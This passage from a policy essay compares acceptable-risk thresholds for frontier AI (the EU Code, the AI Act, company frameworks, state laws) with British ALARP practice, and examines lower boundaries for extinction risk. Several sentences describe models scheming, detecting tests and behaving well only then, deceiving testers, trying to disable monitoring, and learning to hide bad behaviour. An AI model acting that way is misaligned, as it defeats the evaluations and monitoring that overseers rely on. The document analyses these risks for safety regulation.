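If a model qualifies, the company does not have to arrange outside evaluations, give independent evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates it must otherwise send the AI Office for its most capable models. It must still assess the model itself, keep the risks acceptable and report serious incidents. Reports are due within two days if the model contributed to a serious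 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it contributed to a death.

Under HSE's 1992 diagram, nuclear operators could also skip some work, but only if the risk was low. The Code reduces the work for a new model if it resembles a reference model, so the new model can qualify for this relief even if both models' risk is only just acceptable.

The company also chooses the reference model, so it can pick the riskiest one that meets the conditions. On the scale above, suppose the reference model has a risk of 60 and the new model has a risk of 20. The company could loosen the new model's filters until that model's risk reached 60 and still keep the lighter treatment. The Code requires the company to update its report before releasing a deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier reasoning, but the update only has to show that the risk is still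 acceptable.

Small increases could also add up. If each model carries 2% more risk than the one before and serves as the reference for the next, the tenth successor carries 22% more risk than the original model. The rules offer some protection against this, because a newer model can serve as a reference only after completing the full assessment. But it is unclear whether a model that skipped the outside evaluation has completed it.

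Under the Code, a company has no duty to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But the threshold rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model, so one company's decision to publish can end another's duty to protect. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better at, say, designing pathogens.

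### "Acceptable" risk for high-risk systems

Article 9 of the AI Act covers systems for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants. Providers must manage the risks until they judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. Read alone, the article sets another single threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

But the same article also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". This resembles the Medical Device Regulation's duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", and is a stronger continuing duty than any in the Code. It sounds stricter than ALARP because it leaves out cost, but Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate. If providers act as device makers have, they will look for a standard that defines when they have done enough.

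No provider has to comply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment moved the start date for the eight main categories of high-risk use to 2 December 2027 without changing the duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

Article 9 applies only to listed uses, so the provider of a system with no listed use has no duties under it, whatever the system's risk. But Mills notes that a company that repurposes someone else's system for a listed use takes on the provider's duties. Wider use of a system can therefore bring new duties, which rarely happens under the rules for models.

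### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing severe risks. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. A company might set one at the point where a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. According to Koessler and colleagues, the company may go ahead if the model is below the threshold or has adequate safeguards.

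A model can go up to the threshold without the extra safeguards, and the duty to add them starts there. The restored share is again 100%. A developer whose model is just below the threshold could often make it safer very cheaply, but the threshold gives it no reason to.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the companies apply their thresholds differently. Their review draws on the 2025 versions of the frameworks. Meta used thresholds as tripwires that lead to outcomes such as not releasing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI used them more like ladders, with stronger safeguards and security required at each higher level of capability. Under the ladder approach, the duty grows only when a model reaches a new threshold. Between thresholds, a company that has the required safeguards can stop adding more, so the headroom opens up again.

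Some companies also weigh costs and benefits in their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, weighed risks against benefits when it defined the deployment standards in its 2025 policy. A company that does this makes the comparison once, when it writes the standard, whereas ALARP would require it to make the comparison again for each further safeguard.

Risk also depends on factors other than capability, such as the number of users. As an invented example, suppose one user in a million tries to plan a serious attack each year, and a model below the threshold raises each attempt's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. With 10 million users there are 10 attempts, and the model adds 0.001 successful attacks a year. With a billion users it adds 0.1. The risk is a hundred times higher, but the model is no more capable, so it stays below the threshold. A limit on capability alone therefore doesn't cap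 the risk, and it may leave the developer more room than a limit on risk itself would.

The Code partly deals with this by listing the number of users as a possible source of risk that companies should consider. But companies may still define their tiers by capability alone.

The review also found that many companies did not include the safety margins that the Code asks for, and that they mostly judged each risk separately and said little about how to judge the total. Koessler and colleagues use rocket launches to show why the total matters. American regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A developer with separate but equal limits for four kinds of catastrophe may likewise accept a total risk nearly four times as high as each limit.

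### Low ratings and competitors' models

Some risk assessments give their result as a word, such as "low", instead of a number. The Code allows this, and gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples of acceptable scores. Using a word is honest when nobody can defend a number, but it can hide changes in the risk. If a company rates any yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 as low, the risk could rise a hundredfold without changing the rating, and nobody outside the company could tell how much closer it had come to the limit.

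Developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines for this comparison, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If a rival has already released a model that helps attackers, a second model of the same kind may add very little risk, and its developer can call that added risk acceptable.

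This could let the whole industry's risk rise while each company's contribution looks small. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each adds 5% to the existing risk, an increase it considers negligible. After the fifth release, the risk is 28% higher than before the first. The review calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warns that companies may not notice it.

European transport regulators require a new system to be, overall, at least as safe as the existing state of the art. If regulators compare each new system with the safest comparable one, any operator's safety improvement raises the minimum for the next system. Allowing AI developers to compare their models with a careless rival's would instead let one company's neglect lower the standard for all of them. The Code's rule for similar models largely prevents such comparisons, because a company can use a rival's model as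 its reference only if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

### State laws in the United States

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and New York's also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

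A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Low revenue is a reasonable ground for sparing small firms compliance work they may be unable to afford, but not for calling their risks low. The California law leaves the level of acceptable risk to large developers, who write their own thresholds and may change them if they publish their reasons. The law can therefore hold a company only to the lower boundary that the company has set.

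### Whether developers spend safety gains

A hypothetical developer has set its own limit for misuse risk at 100, and its model is at 80. A new filter would halve the risk to 40 at little cost. The developer also wants to double the number of users, which would double the risk. The table shows what each rule would require, with ALARP for comparison.

| Rule | Must the developer add the filter? | If it does, may it then double its users? |
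|---|---|---|
| EU Code, acceptance criteria | No | Yes, if it reassesses the risk where the change is material |
| AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Probably, if technically feasible | Yes, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Capability threshold, model below it | No | Yes, since the model is no more capable |
| California law | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
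| ALARP | Yes, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | Usually, but it must look for further safeguards |

In every row, the developer can probably use the filter to reach more people, which brings the risk back to 80, much as the chemical plant fitted better valves and then doubled its output. ALARP differs mainly in the middle column and in requiring the developer to search for safeguards again after expanding.

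The rules permit developers to release more capable models if better safeguards offset the added risk, but there is very little evidence that developers have made this trade. Companies have released more capable models along with stronger safeguards, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions model releases that triggered new security levels. These releases are consistent with such a trade, but equally consistent with companies raising their safeguards to match capabilities they would have released anyway. Researchers would need estimates of the risk before and after a release to tell which happened, and developers' public documents mostly describe capabilities.

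In one experiment, recounted by Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming here means that a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. If that result carried over to real use, a company could give its models ten times as many tasks and still expect no more instances of scheming than before. This calculation is not evidence that OpenAI increased its models' use in this way.

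The warning about a boiling frog also describes a possibility, so the idea that developers use up safety gains rests mostly on their incentives and on what the rules allow. Both are good reasons to expect it, since developers compete to offer more capable models to more people, but they don't show how often it happens or how much of a gain developers use up.

The Code requires companies to give the AI Office reports that compare a model's risks with and without safeguards and describe how people use the model. By comparing successive reports on the same product, the Office could see whether wider access followed a better safeguard, and whether the remaining risk went back to its old level. The public sees only summaries, and gets none for "similarly safe" models.

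### ALARP in the AI literature

ALARP would add the missing middle region. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues discussed it as a rule for risks between two thresholds, with no further safeguards needed below the lower one. They describe this as common practice in other industries and an option for AI, but don't firmly recommend it. They note that ALARP may keep companies reducing risk, but that critics call it vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation.

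"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" mainly recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. This unreliability also makes it hard to apply ALARP, the duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", because nobody can say whether a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate without some idea of how much risk it removes. British duty holders usually avoid the calculation by following established good practice. AI developers have few settled standards to follow, so for now they would find ALARP harder to apply than a chemical company does.

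They also argue that risk thresholds can keep encouraging companies to invent new safety measures, which may be cheaper and more effective. A company above the limit has this incentive. Once below it, the company still gains from finding a cheaper way to stay there, or a safeguard that lets it release something more capable, but the rule doesn't reward it for reducing risk further.

The 2024 paper and the 2026 review both change the British framework slightly by letting companies accept a risk in the lowest region without doing anything more. This makes the region's boundary a limit on the legal duty to reduce risk, whereas HSE uses it as a limit on enforcement. An AI regulator that followed these accounts would require less of developers at low levels of risk than British law requires of a factory.

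In Britain, HSE's limits and ONR's levels for accidents apply to an individual's risk per year. Koessler and colleagues give the right numbers for the two nuclear limits on a member of the public's risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, but wrongly describe them as risks "per plant-year". Ziosi and colleagues repeat the error.

A plant can pass or fail the same risk limit depending on whether the limit applies to each person or to the public as a whole. Suppose a plant exposes each of 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million risk of death a year, which is the top of the broadly acceptable region. The plant would cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. Someone who read the British limit of tolerable risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, as the chance that the plant kills any member of the public would find the plant's risk about a hundred times too high. The unit would matter even more for AI, because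 a single model may affect billions of people and a company may run dozens of models. A regulator that borrowed the British numbers would first have to decide whether they applied to a person, a model or a company.

### Safety cases and infinite harm

Developers and researchers have also borrowed the safety case from British industry. Several proposals for AI safety cases use a pure threshold rule, under which a developer would argue that the chance of its system causing a catastrophe is below an acceptable level while the system is in use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers in older safety-critical industries often also have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce the risk any further before release.

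Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, criticise the AI proposals for concentrating on release, when a developer tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe. They want safety cases to cover a system's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement. The developer would first try to eliminate each hazard, then reduce what it couldn't eliminate, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it. For example, if it couldn't remove all information about dangerous weapons from the training data, it could train the model to refuse harmful requests and add another safeguard for those that still got through.

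This process comes closer to a continuing duty, because each step starts from the risk that the previous one left. It still needs a rule for when to stop, and the York researchers suggest ALARP. They observe that an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinitely severe, so a model with even a negligible chance of causing one would seem to pose an infinite risk. They argue that under ALARP the company could still release the model if the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

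But the infinity is still a problem under ALARP. If preventing the harm has infinite value, any safeguard that makes it less likely is worth an infinite amount, and no finite cost can be disproportionate. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that helped, including never releasing the model. A developer can use ALARP to decide when to stop adding safeguards only if somebody first puts a finite value on the catastrophe.

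## Whether AI catastrophe could have a lower boundary

A lower boundary appears to avoid the problem of putting a finite value on catastrophe, because it sets a probability at which an AI developer may stop reducing the risk, however large the loss would be. People have proposed several probability thresholds for disasters that would kill everyone, mostly as upper limits. But if developers have no duty to reduce the risk further once it is below an upper limit, they can stop there too.

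### Proposed figures for acceptable risk

Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, interviewed the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. Russell argues that if a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, then an acceptable chance of human extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He gave a different reason in December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and the like, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million a year.

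The nuclear comparison would support a much stricter figure. ONR's draft also uses 1 in 10 million as its lower boundary for accidents that kill 100 or more people. Extinction would kill 80 million times as many people, yet Russell's limit is only 10 to 100 times lower. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 800 trillion a year.

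The asteroid comparison is older than the current debate about AI. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Officials there and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", which would accept an artificial extinction risk below about 1 in a billion a year. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) explains the figure. The chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth is about 1 in 100 million a year, and the extinction risk could be ten times lower because the impact might not kill everyone.

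Kent doubts that one risk can justify another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by saying that far more people die naturally. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since governments are considering ways to deflect asteroids.

Kent's figure comes from a British rule for nuclear waste sites. The National Radiological Protection Board told operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million a year, and set the same figure as a maximum for rare natural events that could do serious harm. Kent assumes that such an event would kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so Kent divides the permitted risk by a billion and gets 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations lowers it to 1 in 10²². The first part of the British rule set a lower boundary, at which operators could stop reducing the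 risk, but Kent turns it into a limit that nobody may exceed.

Kent also recounts the most permissive proposal, from Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of igniting the air or the oceans had exceeded 3 in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the question at the time, later suggested that Compton had made the number up.

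Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. There is little agreement among existing regulators on what such levels should be. Koessler and colleagues found acceptable levels ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. They also report that most regulators seem to have taken their limits from other industries or countries, and that few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis.

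### How far current estimates are from any boundary

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects recent estimates of the actual risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has said up to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction.

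A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. That is 10,000 times HSE's boundary of 1 in a million, and a million times the laxer of Russell's two figures. Russell told Whitworth that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. His arithmetic implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, or roughly 10% over a century, so he was assuming a lower yearly risk than Hubinger's.

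These numbers are informed guesses. Russell says he doesn't know where the widely quoted ones come from, and that nobody can estimate the risk well while researchers don't understand how the systems work. Axios notes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But even if Hubinger's estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000 a year, still ten times HSE's boundary.

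*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the complaint that probabilities of AI catastrophe aren't objective by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching it had no large statistical trials either. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people who manage risk often have to work with rough and disputed expert judgements.

Every proposed boundary is too far below the AI industry's total risk to matter yet. A boundary could matter sooner for a single model, because a developer might accept that the industry is dangerous but argue that its next release adds only 1 in 10 million to the yearly risk.

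### One in a million for eight billion people

HSE's boundary would let a developer stop reducing risk once each person's yearly risk of death is 1 in a million. Across eight billion people, that is an expected 8,000 deaths a year. If people died separately, about that many would die each year, and investigators could study the deaths and prevent some later ones. If one catastrophe would kill everyone, almost every year would pass with no deaths, and the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1 in 10,000. HSE's figure doesn't distinguish the two cases, because each person's own risk is the same in both.

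Some physicists object to multiplying a tiny probability by the world's population, which the leader of CERN's panel on collider safety called "absurd". Kent defends the calculation using the Brookhaven collider. One group of physicists had shown that its chance of destroying the Earth over ten years was below 1 in 50 million. With six billion people alive, a risk at that level would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

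The reply is convincing for a physics experiment. Governments allow technologies that kill far more than 8,000 people a year, such as cars, so expected deaths alone can't show that a risk of 1 in a million is too high for AI. But governments allow cars because of their benefits, and they keep trying to make them safer. A legal boundary would let an AI developer stop trying to reduce the risk once it was below the boundary.

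The spending formula used in British practice shows how much safety work the developer could leave undone. The table uses a value of £2 million per death prevented, with no extra weight for safety.

| Yearly chance of killing everyone | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths per year | Spending worth making per year to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | HSE's boundary for individual risk | 8,000 | £16 billion |
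| 1 in 100 million | Russell's laxer figure | 80 | £160 million |
| 1 in a billion | Russell's stricter figure; the asteroid test | 8 | £16 million |
| 1 in 8 billion | One expected death a year | 1 | £2 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | Kent's figure, present lives only | 0.000008 | £16 |

The same formula gave £200 a year at the British boundary for a plant with 100 neighbours, and that small sum was the main reason for thinking the boundary harmless. For AI, the formula gives £16 billion a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth £8 billion a year, but a developer could refuse it even if it cost only £8 million a year.

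These sums are rough. The £2 million figure reflects British incomes, though a value a tenth as large would still give £1.6 billion. The formula also fails for large risks. At 1% a year it gives £160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year, because what people will pay for small reductions in risk is a poor guide to what they could pay to avoid near-certain disaster.

Counting future generations could raise the figures greatly or only slightly, depending on whether their lives are discounted. Kent assumes that about ten billion people will be alive at any time, each living a hundred years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, more than ten million times the present population, and removing even a 1 in 10¹⁵ risk of it would be worth £200 million a year. But HSE discounts future safety benefits at 1.5% a year.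 At that rate, those future lives count as fewer than seven billion present ones, so including them less than doubles the loss. Kent's approach has some official support, since the radiation board wanted people at any future time to have at least the protection that people have now. Whichever approach is right, the first row of the table is enough to reject HSE's figure as the point where safety duties stop.

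### Many developers and many models

A boundary for each model or developer also allows the total to grow. If 100 independent sources each have a yearly chance of 1 in a million of causing extinction, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year.

Over a century that comes to about 1%. A hundred models is a plausible number, since the experts who led the drafting of Europe's Code of Practice expected hundreds to pass its computing threshold within a few years.

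The sources of risk may not be independent. If all 100 models shared one flaw and would fail in the same circumstances, the total risk could be as low as 1 in a million, because their failures would coincide instead of adding separate chances of extinction. But this dependence also makes the estimates less trustworthy, because developers who rely on the same safety argument will all be wrong if it is wrong. Models may also interact, for instance when one developer's agents negotiate with another's, and assessing either model alone could miss the danger.

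As with the separate limits for rocket launches, the limit for each source must be stricter when there are more sources, so someone has to count them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know very little about how they decide to do so. A regulator that counted only public releases would miss those systems. A developer could also present one large release as five small updates and apply the boundary to each one separately.

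### What testing can show

Suppose a developer wants to show by testing that its model fails less than once in a million trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%, so pn must be at least about 3. The developer therefore needs about three million trials without a failure to show a rate below 1 in a million, and about 300 million to show a rate below Russell's 1 in 100 million.

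Three million trials, which a computer can run, don't represent three million years of use. If a model performs a billion tasks a year and any of them could start a catastrophe, a yearly risk of 1 in a million allows a failure rate of only 1 in 10¹⁵ per task. Showing that directly would take three million billion trials. The trials would also have to be independent and resemble real use, and a million slightly reworded versions of the same request would meet neither condition.

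Testers can't stage a global catastrophe, so they look for warning signs, such as a model trying to switch off its monitoring. Any estimate of how often that behaviour would lead to catastrophe rests on judgement.

The evidence is weaker still if a model can recognise tests. If it detects nine tests out of ten and behaves well whenever it does, only 300,000 of the three million trials are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and they support a limit of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million. If it detects every test, a perfect record is compatible with any failure rate in real use, however many trials are run.

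Physicists had a similar difficulty with the collider. They argued that cosmic rays had been producing comparable collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Kent objects that this puts a bound on the risk but doesn't estimate it. The real risk may well be zero, but anyone relying on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. The bounds also used a looser standard than usual. At the stated level of risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The usual 95% standard would have made the bounds about three times higher.

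Feakins and colleagues would look for most of the evidence in how a system is designed. They write that aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout their design, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. Evidence from design is probably the only way to support a claim about very rare failures. It is still hard to get for AI because nobody can yet inspect a model and trace its behaviour the way an engineer traces a crack in a blade.

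A numerical boundary also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates or have developers split them into parts. For a biological attack, separate assessors would each judge how much a model helps with one stage, from the idea to the release, so that none could steer the final number. But if five assessors each give an estimate that is three times too low and the developer multiplies their results, the final estimate will still be 243 times too low.

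### When the safety argument is the weakest part

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why very low estimates deserve particular suspicion. An expert who calculates a probability of catastrophe is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

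P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The chance that the report contains a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, making the total risk about a thousand times the report's estimate.

An AI developer might calculate a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 10 million, well below HSE's boundary. But if its analysis has a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is just over 1 in 100,000, or ten times the boundary. Only about 1% of that total comes from the risk the developer calculated, so having outsiders search for mistakes in the analysis could change the total far more than halving the calculated risk would.

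The result depends heavily on what people expect if the safety argument fails. For the collider, most physicists would still have expected nothing to happen, because the danger required several unlikely things to be true about matter. For an advanced AI system, somebody who agrees with Hubinger might expect a risk of something like 1% a year. The chance that the safety argument is wrong would then have to be below 1 in 10,000 to keep the total risk below 1 in a million a year. (Hubinger's estimate covers all AI, so the figure for a single model should be lower, though it's unclear by how much.) This is a large part of why people who have read the same safety evidence disagree about it.

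A 1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. In 1954 the American designers of the Castle Bravo bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a gap in its safety case. After they fixed it the risk still looked tiny, but nobody had known that beforehand. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent considers even a 1 in a million chance of error alarmingly high for ruling out global catastrophe.

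If an estimate of 1 in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary estimates, an error might equally mean that the risk is lower than calculated.

Their main remedy is to combine independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that any black holes would evaporate, that they would lose their charge only if they also evaporated, and that stable ones would have destroyed dense stars long ago. An AI developer could combine evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evidence that it has no inclination to use one, and controls that would stop it if it tried. These arguments aren't fully independent, since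 a model capable of deceiving its testers could undermine the first two together.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Philosophers call the idea behind a lower boundary the *de minimis* principle, which allows people to ignore a risk, or treat it quite differently, if it is small enough. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no such threshold belongs in a theory of how people ought to decide. In their view, the principle either would have people ignore risks they shouldn't, even a person's sure death, or can't be used by anyone with limited time and information.

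The effect of the threshold depends on whether it applies to each risk separately or to all of them together. If somebody is certain to die next year in one of ten million equally likely ways, each way has a probability of 1 in 10 million and falls below a threshold of 1 in a million, even though the death is certain. Similarly, an AI developer that lists 5,000 ways its model might cause a catastrophe, and gives each a probability of 1 in 2 million, could unintentionally ignore a total risk of 1 in 400. Adding up the risks first avoids this, but then the developer has to know about every other source of the same harm, including its competitors' unreleased models.

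The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The two sides are partly answering different questions. An inspector with 300 sites to visit has to ignore some risks, and a theory that assumes unlimited time doesn't help much. But a practical rule still has to keep the total risk low, and HSE's does so mainly because few people are near any one plant.

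The philosopher Martin Smith tried to save the de minimis principle by ignoring risks that are sufficiently abnormal, instead of those below some probability. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would need special explanation. A particular lottery ticket winning is improbable but normal, whereas a table suddenly turning to dust is abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments against this version. Even if it survived them, it might not help AI developers. If a model learned the wrong goal in training and pursued it, that would need an explanation, but researchers already have one, so the risk might not be abnormal enough to ignore.

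The strongest reason for a cut-off is that tiny chances of vast losses can otherwise dominate every decision. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a wallet and threatens to destroy an unimaginable number of lives if refused. The threat is almost certainly false, but if the number is large enough, the expected loss exceeds the value of the wallet. Kent's figure of 10¹⁷ future lives can have a similar effect. With that many lives at stake, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of causing extinction means an expected loss of 100 lives, and it is hard to be sure that an ordinary business decision carries a smaller risk.

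Ord and colleagues answer part of this objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. Kent adds that an experiment may also have a minute chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. The reply doesn't cover dangers that have a plausible mechanism and a truly minute probability, so a cut-off might still be needed for those.

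The argument for ignoring minute probabilities may be sound, but it supports a cut-off many orders of magnitude below HSE's one in a million. Lottery companies rely on longer odds than that, and aircraft designers work to one in a billion per flight hour. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

### Other ways to draw the line

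A regulator could design a boundary specifically for AI. Suppose 100 developers each have one model with an estimated yearly chance of 1 in 5 million of killing everyone. One developer could halve its model's risk with a safeguard that costs £50 million a year. That would prevent 800 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth £1.6 billion.

| Rule | Must the developer add the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Boundary in law at 1 in a million | No |
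| Boundary on the regulator's attention at 1 in a million | Yes, but the regulator won't ask for it |
| Boundary scaled to the number of people exposed | Yes, and the model remains far above the boundary |
| Budget of 1 in a million shared equally by all 100 models | Yes, and it must then cut the remaining risk tenfold |
| Boundary of 1 in a million that becomes ten times stricter after two years | Not in the first two years |
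| Cost test without a boundary | Yes, since the benefit is 32 times the cost |

Limiting only the regulator's attention is closest to HSE's approach. In Britain the continuing duty still has some force below the line, because a court can convict an employer after a fatal accident. After human extinction there would be no courts, so if the regulator didn't enforce the duty beforehand, nobody would, and the boundary would in effect limit the legal duty itself. The approach makes more sense for AI accidents that kill a few people. It would also save an AI regulator less work than it saves HSE, because HSE oversees a very large number of workplaces, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

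The boundary could be lowered as the number of people at risk rises, so that expected deaths stay constant. A plant at HSE's boundary with 100 neighbours causes 0.0001 expected deaths a year. Keeping to that figure for eight billion people allows a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 80 trillion, and removing a risk that small would be worth only £200 a year. This answers the objection about money, because a developer who stopped there would forgo almost no worthwhile safety spending. But no developer could show that its risk was that low. The choice of 100 neighbours is also arbitrary, and starting from a plant with 10,000 would allow a risk 100 times higher. Scaling is more useful for smaller disasters. For one that kills 1,000 people, it gives a boundary of 1 in 10 million a year, which is within the range that regulators already use.

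A shared risk budget would limit the total risk from many sources, which the American policy of 1990 did not do because it capped each practice separately. The budget would be hard to allocate, because when a 101st developer appeared, the regulator would have to either shrink everyone's share or make the newcomer obtain one from another developer. A national regulator also can't limit developers in other countries, who could cause human extinction too. And if current estimates are even roughly right, the industry has already exceeded any plausible budget, so the rule would amount to a ban until the risk fell. Russell might accept that, since he signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until it could be made safely.

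A boundary that tightens as methods improve would keep some pressure on developers. But if it tightens because developers have done well, as the British nuclear dose objectives did in 2006, they have a reason to hold back on safety improvements. Announcing the dates and levels in advance would remove that incentive, but nobody knows what AI safety methods will achieve in two years. The regulator could instead tighten the boundary whenever researchers demonstrated a cheap new safeguard. It would then do better to require the safeguard and drop the numerical boundary, which is how good practice already works in British law.

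The cost test needs no lower boundary, because the spending it requires falls as the risk falls. It does require an estimate of how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which AI developers rarely have, but the potential loss is so large that even a very rough estimate is useful. A safeguard that costs £10 million a year is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1.6 billion. To reject it under the gross disproportion standard, a developer would have to show that the reduction was even smaller, which it could seldom do for a safeguard that plausibly works.

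The test could therefore demand too much. Almost any measure might lower the risk by 1 in a billion, and some would raise it. For example, training a model not to show bad behaviour can simply teach it to hide that behaviour. A regulator would have to ask for some evidence that a measure works before making the developer pay for it. It would also have to say whether delaying or cancelling a release counts as a measure. British practice mostly avoids that question by treating closure as the limit of what an operator can do, but it may be the most important question for AI.

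### What a boundary could still do for AI

Safety researchers are scarce, and a rule that made them analyse every remote possibility would take them away from likelier ones. With a lower boundary, they could stop analysing a risk once they had shown it fell below that level. If a team of ten spends a month on a risk of 1 in a trillion, it loses ten person-months of work on risks that may be a billion times larger.

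Delaying an AI system can also cause deaths. Suppose a system would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a safeguard would hold it back by a month, causing about 830 deaths. If the safeguard removes an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths a year and offsets the delay in less than six weeks. If it removes a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, it prevents 80 expected deaths a year and takes more than ten years to offset the delay. On these figures, and ignoring future generations, a developer could reasonably stop adding safeguards around Russell's limit, but not at HSE's.

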